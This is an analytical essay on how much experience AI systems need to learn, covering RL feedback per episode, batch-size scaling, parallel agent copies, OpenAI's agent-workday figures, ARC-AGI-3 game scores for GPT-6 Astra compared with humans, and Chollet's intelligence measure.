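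Gains per episode also change greatly within a single run. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 1,024 attempts per training step. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7.1% to 41.3% by step 50, after 51,200 attempts and therefore at most 51,200 bits. It levelled off at 50–54% after about 150 steps and did not improve over the next 310 steps, or about 317,000 attempts.

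This is possible because the 50% success rate is an average over many problems. A result carries the most information when the model has a near 50% chance of solving that particular problem. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, every result is predictable and I(p) is zero for every problem.

### The success rate at the start

In GRPO, a common RL method for language models, how much the model learns from an attempt depends explicitly on its success rate. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts pass or all fail, no score differs from the average, so the group has no effect on the weights. With N attempts and a success rate of p, this happens with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of eight, that is under 1% of the time when the model succeeds on half its attempts,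 and 92% of the time when it succeeds on one in a hundred.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports results for three versions of a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, which produced a target behaviour in 8%, 0.3% and 0% of attempts before RL. After RL, the version that started at 8% produced the behaviour in more than 90% of attempts. The other two did not acquire it.

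Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, derived how many graded attempts a simplified language model needs to learn when each question has one correct response. The number grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the model initially gives the correct response. For responses the model has almost no chance of producing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Grading each token as the model writes it removes this exponential growth and makes the number roughly proportional to length.

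Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If something checks each step before the model starts the next, the model needs about two tries per step, or about 40 in all.

A model may need less pretraining than one would expect before RL becomes useful. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL improved a model with a billion weights on school maths problems after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny amount by current standards. But these results come from the runs that worked, and some runs from early checkpoints failed.

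### Getting more out of each episode

The one-bit ceiling applies only to a pass-or-fail result. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines compares ordinary RL to learning chess by being told only who won. Its alternative is like having a coach grade every move. The student model attempts a problem, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. Training then pushes the student away from tokens the teacher was unlikely to write.

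Qwen's developers compared RL with distillation from a teacher model, using the same starting point for both. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6% on a maths competition, while distillation took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. Those hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer working on the most capable model in the world has no stronger one to learn from.

Not every graded token is useful for training. *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that most graded tokens receive almost no credit or blame, while a few large penalties can dominate training. Applying the teacher's feedback selectively made training up to 12 times as sample-efficient as other recent methods.

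A model can learn from written feedback without a stronger teacher. A program that fails usually produces an error message, but ordinary RL uses only the fact that it failed. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the message to the same model and have it reassess each token of its original attempt. Training then moves the model towards the choices it would make with the message in its context. On programming problems, the method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts and eventually reached 48.8%, compared with GRPO's 41.2%.

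Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that using standard RL to train a model to answer, read feedback and try again improved its second answer but barely changed its first. The model had learned to use the feedback when it was there. They got better first answers by training the model to produce its revised answer straight away, or to predict the feedback.

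The advantage of richer feedback can also depend on how long training runs. Hübotter and colleagues tested a version of their method on science questions with only pass-or-fail rewards, using the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failures. On biology questions with Qwen3-8B, it led GRPO by 50.6% to 35.1% after one hour of training. After five hours, GRPO led by 59.9% to 56.8%.

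## Can many copies learning at once replace one learner with more time?

Ten copies of an AI system running for one hour use as many instance-hours as one copy running for ten. The ten copies can learn about as much as the single one if they pool their results often enough. Copies that seldom do so duplicate much of each other's work. Beyond a certain number of copies, even frequent pooling is not enough to match a single copy that runs for the same total time.

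### Averaging the experience of many copies

When copies train together, each uses its own experience to calculate a gradient, which is a proposed change to their shared weights. The training program averages these gradients before it updates the weights. A gradient from one example is noisy because it partly reflects that example's quirks. Averaging reduces this noise, but once most of it is gone, adding more copies barely changes the average.

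McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the resources a run needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates, which must happen one after another, and E is the number of training examples. S_min is the fewest updates needed to reach the target with unlimited examples, and E_min is the fewest examples needed to reach it with unlimited updates. The table assumes S_min is 10,000 and E_min is 10 million.

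| Examples per update | Updates | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

The first column is the batch size, which equals the number of copies if each supplies one example per update. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 divides the length of the run by 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as many examples. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 shortens the run by only 8% and uses about nine times as many examples. If every update takes the same time, instance-hours grow in proportion to the number of examples.

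The ratio E_min/S_min, here 1,000, is the critical batch size. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

The formula comes from how much progress one update can make. With batch size B, the best possible improvement from an update is 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of what a noise-free gradient would allow. B_noise, the noise scale, is roughly the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If B_noise is 1,000, an update with a batch of 1,000 makes half the maximum progress, and one with a batch of 10,000 makes 91%. A run that would need S_min updates with noise-free gradients therefore needs S_min(1 + B_noise/B) updates, and multiplying by B gives the number of examples.

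McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image, language and game-playing tasks, tuning the size of the updates separately for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures, to at least 10 million observations, for the five-a-side version of Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Because the range is so wide, no single rate for converting copies into time would work for all these tasks.

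The critical batch size also rises during a run, typically tenfold or more, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. Merrill, Arora and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) that the critical batch size in language-model pretraining starts near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off. They trained OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, using small batches at first and larger ones later. Their run reached a slightly better result than the original with 43% fewer updates.

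Longer runs can use more copies, though not in proportion to their length. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a fit for a model with 302 million weights in which the critical batch size grows with D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Training on ten times as much text would then allow batches about three times as large, but it would still require more than three times as many sequential updates.

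Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, addresses a flaw in the 2018 formula. The formula implies that a batch of one always makes the best use of data, whereas in practice, with the usual method of updating language models, a batch can be too small as well as too large. Schaipp predicts the model's error from separate terms for batch size and updates:

error = L₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

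N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of updates. The other symbols are fitted constants. A bigger batch shrinks only the term with M, so it cannot fully make up for too few updates. In Schaipp's fit, the best way to use ten times as much data is with batches 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many updates. Model size hardly affects the critical batch size. These conclusions agree with earlier measurements, but the formula is less reliable for predicting the error itself. On one of the two collections of training runs, L₀ came out at about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

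The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning for language models. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO until it scored about 77% on competition maths, using the same amount of hardware for every run.

| Responses per update | Updates | Responses in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
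| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Up to 8,192 responses per update, larger batches reduced the number of updates needed without increasing the total number of responses. Above that size, the run needed 60% more responses. These counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. The time fell by at most 29% because the hardware stayed the same, and the gain came from generating more responses in parallel on each chip. With enough extra chips, the six-update run could finish sooner than the others. But a model writes each response one token at a time, so six updates take at least as long as writing six long responses in a row.

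The gains also depended on retuning. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without raising the learning rate, the run needed 67% more responses and took 42% longer.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between copies. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with versions of PPO, whose critic reduces noise but can introduce a consistent bias. On a pendulum swing-up task, GRPO overtook the version that relied most on its critic once each update used 4 attempts of 5 actions, 256 attempts of 25 actions, or 65,536 attempts of 200 actions. Longer attempts meant there was more noise for extra copies to average away. The critic's bias remained at every batch size because all the copies shared it.

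### Copies that rarely compare results

Copies that average their gradients exchange results at every update. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) examines how much k learners can gain if they exchange results only once, at the end. The learners face n options, each of which pays out at random around an unknown average, and must find the option with the highest average in as few tries as possible.

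Learners that never communicate each need as many tries as one learner working alone. A simple majority vote does not help. It is reliable only if each learner already has a reasonable chance of being right, and reaching that point takes about as many tries as solving the problem alone.

Hillel and colleagues found a better method:

1. Each learner picks a random subset of the options, about n/√k of them (the exact method uses six times as many).
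2. It spends half its tries finding the best option in the subset.
3. It spends the other half measuring that option's average payout more precisely.
4. The learners report their choices and measurements. Among the options that more than √k learners chose, the group picks the one with the highest average.

If k learners each search a subset of the options that is √k times smaller than the full set, each needs about √k times fewer tries. About one learner in √k has the best option in its subset, so about √k learners can vote for it. The speed-up is therefore about √k, or 10 for 100 learners, ignoring constants and logarithms.

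They also proved that no method can do better in general if the learners share results only once, at the end. Suppose one option out of 10,000 pays 0.51 on average, another pays 0.49, and the rest pay nothing. One learner needs roughly 10,000 tries to find the two that pay and another 10,000 to tell which is better. For a hundredfold speed-up, 100 learners could make only 200 tries each. About two of them would find the best option, and together they could test it at most 400 times. With 2,000 tries each, about 20 would find it, and together they would have enough tries left to tell that it is better.

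In this example, the learners could solve the problem by sharing results halfway through. They could divide up the search, report the two options that give rewards, and then all test those two. A few hundred tries each would be enough.

Harder cases need more exchanges. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, studied a problem in which half the options are clearly bad, a quarter are somewhat closer to the best, an eighth closer still, and so on. Each exchange shows the learners which options to examine next. For learners with a fixed number of tries, Tao and colleagues obtained a speed-up of about K^((R−1)/R), where K is the number of learners and R is one more than the number of exchanges. For 1,000 learners, ignoring logarithmic factors, that gives:

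| Exchanges | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 178 |
| 6 | 373 |

A thousand learners that each work for an hour and compare results once use 1,000 instance-hours, but in the hardest cases they get only about as far as one learner would in 32 hours. This is because the single learner can change course after every try, while the thousand can do so together only once. The chance to adapt is therefore a separate resource, which a count of instance-hours leaves out. The formula of McCandlish and colleagues includes a minimum number of updates, which reflects a similar limit because each update lets all the copies act on what they have learned so far.

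### Independent attempts at the same task

A language-model agent at work usually keeps the same weights, so a simple way to use more copies is to let each attempt the task separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 32 attempts give 97%.

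The formula is misleading when p is an average over many tasks, because a model may solve some of them easily and others almost never. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave several models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. Tmax-9B, a small model, succeeded in 55.1% of attempts and solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once. If every task had a 55.1% success rate, three attempts at each would have solved 91% of them, and 32 would have solved virtually all.

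Still, the extra attempts helped considerably. With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved more tasks than GLM-5.2, a stronger model, solved with one (72.8%). With more attempts, GLM-5.2 also improved, to 92.0%.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for shared failures. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, k attempts are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, 32 attempts are worth about 4.4 independent ones, and even a million are worth fewer than 5.

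Copies of a model can vary independently and still share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from the same model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, with correlations close to zero. But that average was often wrong, and collecting more answers doesn't correct it. Without this shared error, averaging 30 answers would have cut the total error by 57–85%, depending on the model and the question set.

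Using different models may not help much, because their average errors on the same questions were also strongly correlated (about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Even when one attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise it. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but many tasks have no such check. The usual substitute is a majority vote, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts would almost never be right, which is worse than a single attempt. Yet the formula would give a success rate of nearly 100%, because at least one of those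 attempts is almost certain to be right.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent that continues a single attempt can build on what it has already found out, while independent copies cannot use each other's findings. That may explain why one long run of Claude Opus 4.8 beat the best of six short ones on *EdgeBench*.

*ReAPO* (2026) tested a small version of this idea on competition maths. One method made independent first attempts. The other made half as many, but allowed a second attempt whenever a checking program found the first had failed. With small budgets the independent attempts did about as well, but with large ones the retries were more efficient, matching the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

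*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite result on the same maths competition. For all three models tested, a majority vote among independent attempts beat a sequence in which each attempt could draw on the earlier ones. Feedback probably explains the difference. In *ReAPO*, the model made its second attempt with the information that its first answer was wrong. In the sequential runs that lost to voting, the model was only prompted to start another round. Without feedback on its earlier answer, a model may keep a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

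The benefit of running copies in parallel also depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts worked best on questions the model could answer directly and worst in environments that changed as the model acted. In those environments, every new copy has to repeat the early work.

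### Copies that share notes

Copies can also avoid repeating work by writing down what they learn. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents each worked through 50 questions, sharing their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them, and reached a success rate of 0.62. The paper compares them with one agent that worked through 500 questions and concludes that sharing reduced the trial and error each agent needed in proportion to the number of agents.

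That would be a tenfold speed-up, but the experiment's design favoured this result. The ten agents had the same 50 questions in different orders, so one agent's notes were often useful to another. The reported success rate is also that of the last agent in each round, which could read what the other nine had just written. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use each other's notes, but not that ten agents working at the same time would learn ten times as fast.

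The gains are smaller when the notes come from a different system. *EpiCon* (2026) gave agent systems a fixed bank of notes that other systems built. Scores rose by an average of 3.2 points across 11 benchmarks when the notes came from a system with a different model, and by 4.2 points when they came from one with a different harness. Notes from another harness could also improve the system that built the original bank, though not on every benchmark.

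Sharing everything also has a drawback, since it gives each agent more to read. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents work on the same task in parallel, and a small trained controller decides which findings to put in a common memory. These teams finished considerably faster than teams with no common memory, and their results were as good or better. So the teams without a common memory had used a substantial part of their instance-hours repeating each other's steps.

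So far, copies pool experience more dependably through shared weights than through notes. In Li and colleagues' runs, batches eight times as large needed an eighth of the updates and no extra responses. The experiments with notes don't establish a comparable rate at which parallel experience can replace sequential experience.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the best-known recent figure in instance-hours. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 coding-agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

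An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. OpenAI adds up the running time of all the agents and compares it with the working time of everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The data cover most of the organisation's use of coding agents.

Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That could mean three agents running during office hours or one agent running day and night. The figure does not distinguish between these cases, although one agent working for 24 hours can build on its own results in a way that three agents working for eight hours each cannot.

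Agents can also start other agents, called subagents. OpenAI states that it includes subagents when counting how many agents researchers run at once, and Jungco reports that the runtime figure includes them too. An agent that divides a job among five subagents may therefore add several times as many hours to the total for the same job.

AI use also varies widely between researchers. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If running time is roughly as uneven as spending, many researchers have much less than the average of 3.1 agent-workdays to draw on.

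Runtime measures input to the research, so an hour counts the same whether the agent fixes a serious bug or pursues a mistaken idea. The agents also used human time. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

Measures closer to output did rise. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the computing power available to researchers had also grown significantly, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the agents. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), classifies agent usage as an input and lines of code and experiments as outputs.

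OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. Suppose agents speed up 60% of a project by a factor of 3.1, and people must do the other 40% at their usual speed before or after the agents' part. The whole project then goes about 1.7 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could speed it up by a factor of at most 2.5. Economic growth models that assume diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel make a related adjustment.

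## Does AI need more practice than a person to learn a new game?

The best AI systems can now learn some unfamiliar games with fewer actions than a typical person. In 2015, a leading Atari program needed more than 460 times as much play as the human player it was compared with. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the median person on a set of puzzle games it had never seen. But it cost about 25 times as much per game as a paid human player, and almost certainly used far more energy.

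### Atari, from 926 hours to two

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, while DQN played for about 926 hours (38.6 days). DQN exceeded 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people learn so much faster because they already understand objects, causes and goals.

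Later programs closed the gap in playing time. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions on each of 26 games, which is 1.85 hours of play per game at four frames per action. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues' program EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% within this limit, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. BBF, which Max Schwarzer and colleagues presented in 2023, also reached roughly human level.

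BBF and EfficientZero both did much more computing than DQN for each moment of play. DQN updated its network once every four actions, while BBF made eight updates per action, 32 times as many, and had a larger network. BBF still made fewer updates overall, about 800,000 compared with 12.5 million, because its run was much shorter. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to simulate about 50 continuations before every move, and the two-hour figure doesn't include this simulated play.

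The human standard was also low. In Montezuma's Revenge, the tester scored fewer than 5,000 points, while the human record is over 1.2 million. "Human-level" on Atari means roughly as good as one person after a short introduction. Researchers have also spent years tuning their methods on the same few dozen games, so a good Atari score is weak evidence of how a program would handle a game its developers had never seen.

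### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation argued in 2025 that interactive tests, unlike tests with fixed questions, can measure how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes three sets of games: 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for competitions.

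Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols.

Each game has at least six levels. The first teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

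An action is a turn in which the player submits a move that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. The game waits for each move, so a player who thinks for an hour gets the same score as one who makes the same move in a second. The paper lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that a test could measure, but uses the number of actions to stand for them all, which it calls an "opinionated decision".

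To see how well people do, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts, which took 428 hours in total and a median of 7.4 minutes each. Each person could try a given game only once. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it solved it. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would fail many of them. The results for the public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%.

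### How the score rewards efficiency

If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the score for the level is

(h/a)².

With a human baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the score were the ratio of human actions to system actions, rather than the square of that ratio, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous.

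Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. A system that completes only the first five levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%, on that game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The score for a single level is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut does not dominate the result. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%.) A system reaches 115% with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a slight advantage over people can earn the same score as a large one.

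At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player because comparison with a near-best run partly measured luck. In one game, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well the player continued. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, because one weak level could keep a player below 100% overall even if they easily beat the baseline on most levels.

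ARC Prize put the combined effect at only half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. But the change makes it easier to claim that a system has beaten people. Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 40 actions and the median player in 60. An AI system that takes 50 is less efficient than the old baseline but more efficient than the new one. The median also excludes anyone who didn't complete the level.

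### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best frontier model at the March 2026 launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any level that a model completes scores at least 4%. A model would score 0.5% if it completed only the first level of one in ten six-level games, at human efficiency. Because of the cutoff, the test could not show that AI needed vastly more practice than people, and we don't know how many more actions the models would have needed to finish.

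OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games.

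François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost, but that harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now publishes a result from each of two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

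ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's. The full runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The cost per game, shown here for four reasoning levels, is the cost of the full run divided by the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $475 per game | 98.6%, $315 per game |
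| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

More reasoning generally made the runs cheaper. With the provider harness, Astra cost 35% more with reasoning turned off than at the maximum setting. This is probably because each action requires another request to the model, so more reasoning can save money overall if it leads to fewer wasted actions.

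The 62.7% is hard to translate into an amount of practice. Astra could have scored it by using about 26% more actions than the baseline on every level, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest.

In ARC Prize's action counts for the provider harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need substantially more exploration than people, even on games they could solve. It now reports that brute-force methods still do, but that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has understood the rules.

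The action count includes the moves needed to carry out a solution as well as those spent exploring, so halving it doesn't mean Astra learned the rules from half as much experience. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions, the median person uses 60, and Astra uses 29. If both explored first and then played perfectly, the person spent 40 actions exploring and Astra spent 9, less than a quarter as many. If the person learned the rules quickly and then took a roundabout route, the two could have spent nearly the same number of actions exploring. ARC Prize estimates the shortest solution for a player who already knows the rules, so it could separate exploration from carrying out the solution.

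Other companies' models caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Smaller models are still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

The harness still affects the scores of the strongest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score falls from 100% to 70.3% under the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

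### The same games in money, energy and time

Astra clearly wins when experience is counted in actions, but not in the other units. The table uses the maximum-effort run with the provider harness because that is the run with published action counts.

| Unit | Person | Astra | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level, with the median person as 100 | 100 | About 48 | Astra |
| Money per game attempted | $12.78 | $315 | Person |
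| Energy per game attempted | 3.3 watt-hours (brain only) | Not published | Person, almost certainly |
| Elapsed time per game | 7.4 minutes | Not published | Unknown |

ARC Prize calculated the $12.78 by dividing the $115 session fee by the roughly nine games a participant tried. On that basis, Astra was about 25 times as expensive, or about 71 times with the standard harness and no reasoning.

The gap is smaller per game solved, because people failed more often than Astra. People had a 42% success rate on the public games, so each game they solved cost about $30 in session fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra finished nearly every game, so its cost per solved game was about nine times the human cost. The gap would be narrower still on the semi-private games, which are harder for people than the public ones.

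A cheaper AI system could reverse the result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC Prize agent that runs an open model on a single GPU. The agent tests its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour and the run covers 55 games, each game costs about 33 cents, a small fraction of what a person costs. This excludes the cost of developing and training a system specifically for the benchmark, but the entry fee for a human player doesn't have to cover such costs either.

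ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts. Over a 90-minute session, that is 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $315 per game is about 470,000 times as much, but the $315 is a retail price, which also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit.

Even so, Astra almost certainly used more energy than the brain. If electricity made up just 1% of the price, at the same rate of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra would have used nearly 16 kilowatt-hours per game, more than 4,700 times as much as the brain. Counting the person's whole body, which uses around 100 watts, would reduce the ratio only fivefold.

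Elapsed time is the least certain measure. ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both. The provider harness was about 3.66 times as fast in total and used 49% fewer tokens, but ARC Prize does not give the times in minutes. Frieder's nine hours for 55 games would average just under ten minutes each, close to the human median. But the system runs several agents at once, so an individual game may take much longer.

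### Does thinking count as practice?

The strongest reason for counting only actions is that thinking provides no new evidence about a game. A player who has never pressed a button can imagine many things it might do, but has to press it to find out what it does. The number of actions therefore limits how much a player can have observed. A chip that is twice as fast halves the playing time but doesn't change the number of actions.

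Counting actions is also useful when trials are scarce, as with physical robots, or when mistakes are dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards.

But thinking can replace practice. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For tu93, Astra wrote one program to find routes through the maze, added others for combat and patrols, and checked their predictions against the actual game. A program like this can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game without using any counted actions. ARC Prize warns that the PRO-LONG results are not comparable with the human tests, because the participants had no such tools. The 51.7% saving came from the provider harness, so it did not depend on PRO-LONG, but Astra could still reason at length before every move.

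People and models also had different reasons to save actions. The participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per game solved, so they had more reason to save time than actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Some participants did restart levels to find a more efficient solution, but they weren't paid more for it. The human baseline may therefore be higher than it would be if people were paid to use fewer actions. ARC Prize could check this by testing a new group with a bonus for doing so.

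José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe argued for using physical time in *Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test* (2010). They built on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. That definition ignores how long the agent takes to act, so an agent that needed a century for each move could score as well as one that made the same moves immediately.

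Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test timed by an ordinary clock. The agent interacts with a series of environments at its own pace, and the examiner can stop the test at any moment and get a score. The longer the test runs, the more reliable the score becomes. The same test was meant to work for people, animals and machines of any speed.

If a test is timed by a clock, a fast but unintelligent agent may do well just by acting more often. One proposed test therefore uses only environments in which random behaviour earns an average reward of zero. An agent could still act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop, so the test also adjusts the average to make a good score fade if the agent stops interacting.

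A clock-based score would still make the same model look more intelligent on faster chips, even though it learned no more from each interaction. This is a defect in a study of how well a system learns from limited evidence, but speed is part of the ability being measured if the question is what the system could do in a crisis or in competition with people.

Astra's results support the claim that it needs fewer interactions with these games than the median person who solves them, but they don't establish that it learns them in less time. The count of interactions also starts at the first move, so it excludes the model's training and the person's upbringing. ARC Prize already plots scores against cost. If it added the minutes per game, readers could make the comparison that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted.

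A harder test would let the game continue while the player thinks. People play Atari games this way, but the emulators that researchers use normally pause until the program has chosen its next move.

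## Should pretraining, childhood and evolution count as experience?

Whether people or AI systems learn faster depends on when we start counting experience. The action counts that put GPT-6 Astra ahead on the ARC-AGI-3 games leave out its training, people's upbringing and the evolution of their brains. But if all of that counts, practice on the game barely changes the total, since fifty moves are negligible next to trillions of training tokens.

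### Chollet's formula

Before designing ARC-AGI-3, Chollet proposed a way to count both earlier learning and practice in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Its score on a task is roughly

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Difficulty is how far the test demands something other than what worked in training.

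Chollet measures these terms by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use X. Then

priors = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

experience = sum over all steps of [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S)

difficulty = H(S | starting system, shortest program that was perfect in training) / H(S).

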